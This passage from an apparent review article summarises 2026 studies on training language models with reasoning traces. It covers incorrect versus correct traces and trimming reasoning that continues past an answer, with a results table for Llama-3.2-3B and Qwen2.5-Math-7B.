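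Later studies support the main finding. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) sampled 48,000 traces from Qwen3-4B and found that training only on the incorrect ones kept most of the gain in mathematics. The differences in science and coding were similarly small. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on all 1,000 collected traces scored 50.0 percent on AIME 2025 and 53.3 percent on HMMT 2025, another competition, while one trained on only the 421 correct traces scored 43.3 and 33.3 percent. The larger set had more than twice as many traces, which alone could explain the difference. Filtering for correct answers had also removed many of the long attempts at hard problems.

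These results are consistent with the EntroCoT experiments, in which Li and colleagues (a different group) improved training by removing traces that had bad steps but reached the right answer. In both cases, the quality of the steps mattered in ways that checking the final answer did not reveal.

### Text that continues after the answer

A trace can also continue too long after sound reasoning. In *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 4,780 traces with right answers and had a 27-billion-parameter model mark where the answer already had enough support. They deleted only the reasoning between that point and the final answer, then trained models on the original and shortened versions. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AMC23 and GSM8K.

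| Trained model | Source of traces | Original traces | Shortened traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek | 41.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek | 81.3% | 83.3% |

The weaker model gained about nine points, and its responses became much shorter. The stronger model's gain is less certain. It came mostly from AMC23, where 7.5 points is three problems, and the model's MATH-500 score fell slightly with the Qwen traces.

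To test whether any shortening would help, He and colleagues cut the end off each DeepSeek trace at a random sentence, removing about as much text on average as their method did. Llama-3.2-3B then scored only 29.0 percent, well below its score with the full traces. Random cuts can remove steps that the solution needs, so this result shows that the position of the cut matters but doesn't rule out some benefit from shorter text. When a small model trained to predict the right place to cut replaced the large editor, Llama-3.2-3B scored 45.2 percent, close to the 49.3 percent it reached with the large editor. However, the small model's cuts slightly lowered the stronger model's score on the Qwen traces.

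One possible explanation comes from using a separate model to measure how predictable the gold answer was from the trace so far. The answer became easier to predict during the part that the editor kept, and harder again as the deleted text was added back. Training on the full traces may therefore teach a model to go back over questions it has already answered. But some of the deleted text may have been useful checking, which the experiment doesn't distinguish from aimless repetition.

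*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) similarly finds that the middle of traces contains redundant segments that training can do without. Li and colleagues' deletions did harm because they also removed steps that later steps relied on.

Extra text after the conclusion also lowers causal importance. Once the model has settled on its answer, later cuts don't change that answer's probability, so they add zero to the sum while *T* keeps growing. If the second half of a trace comes after that point, it halves the score, even if the model needed every step in the first half.
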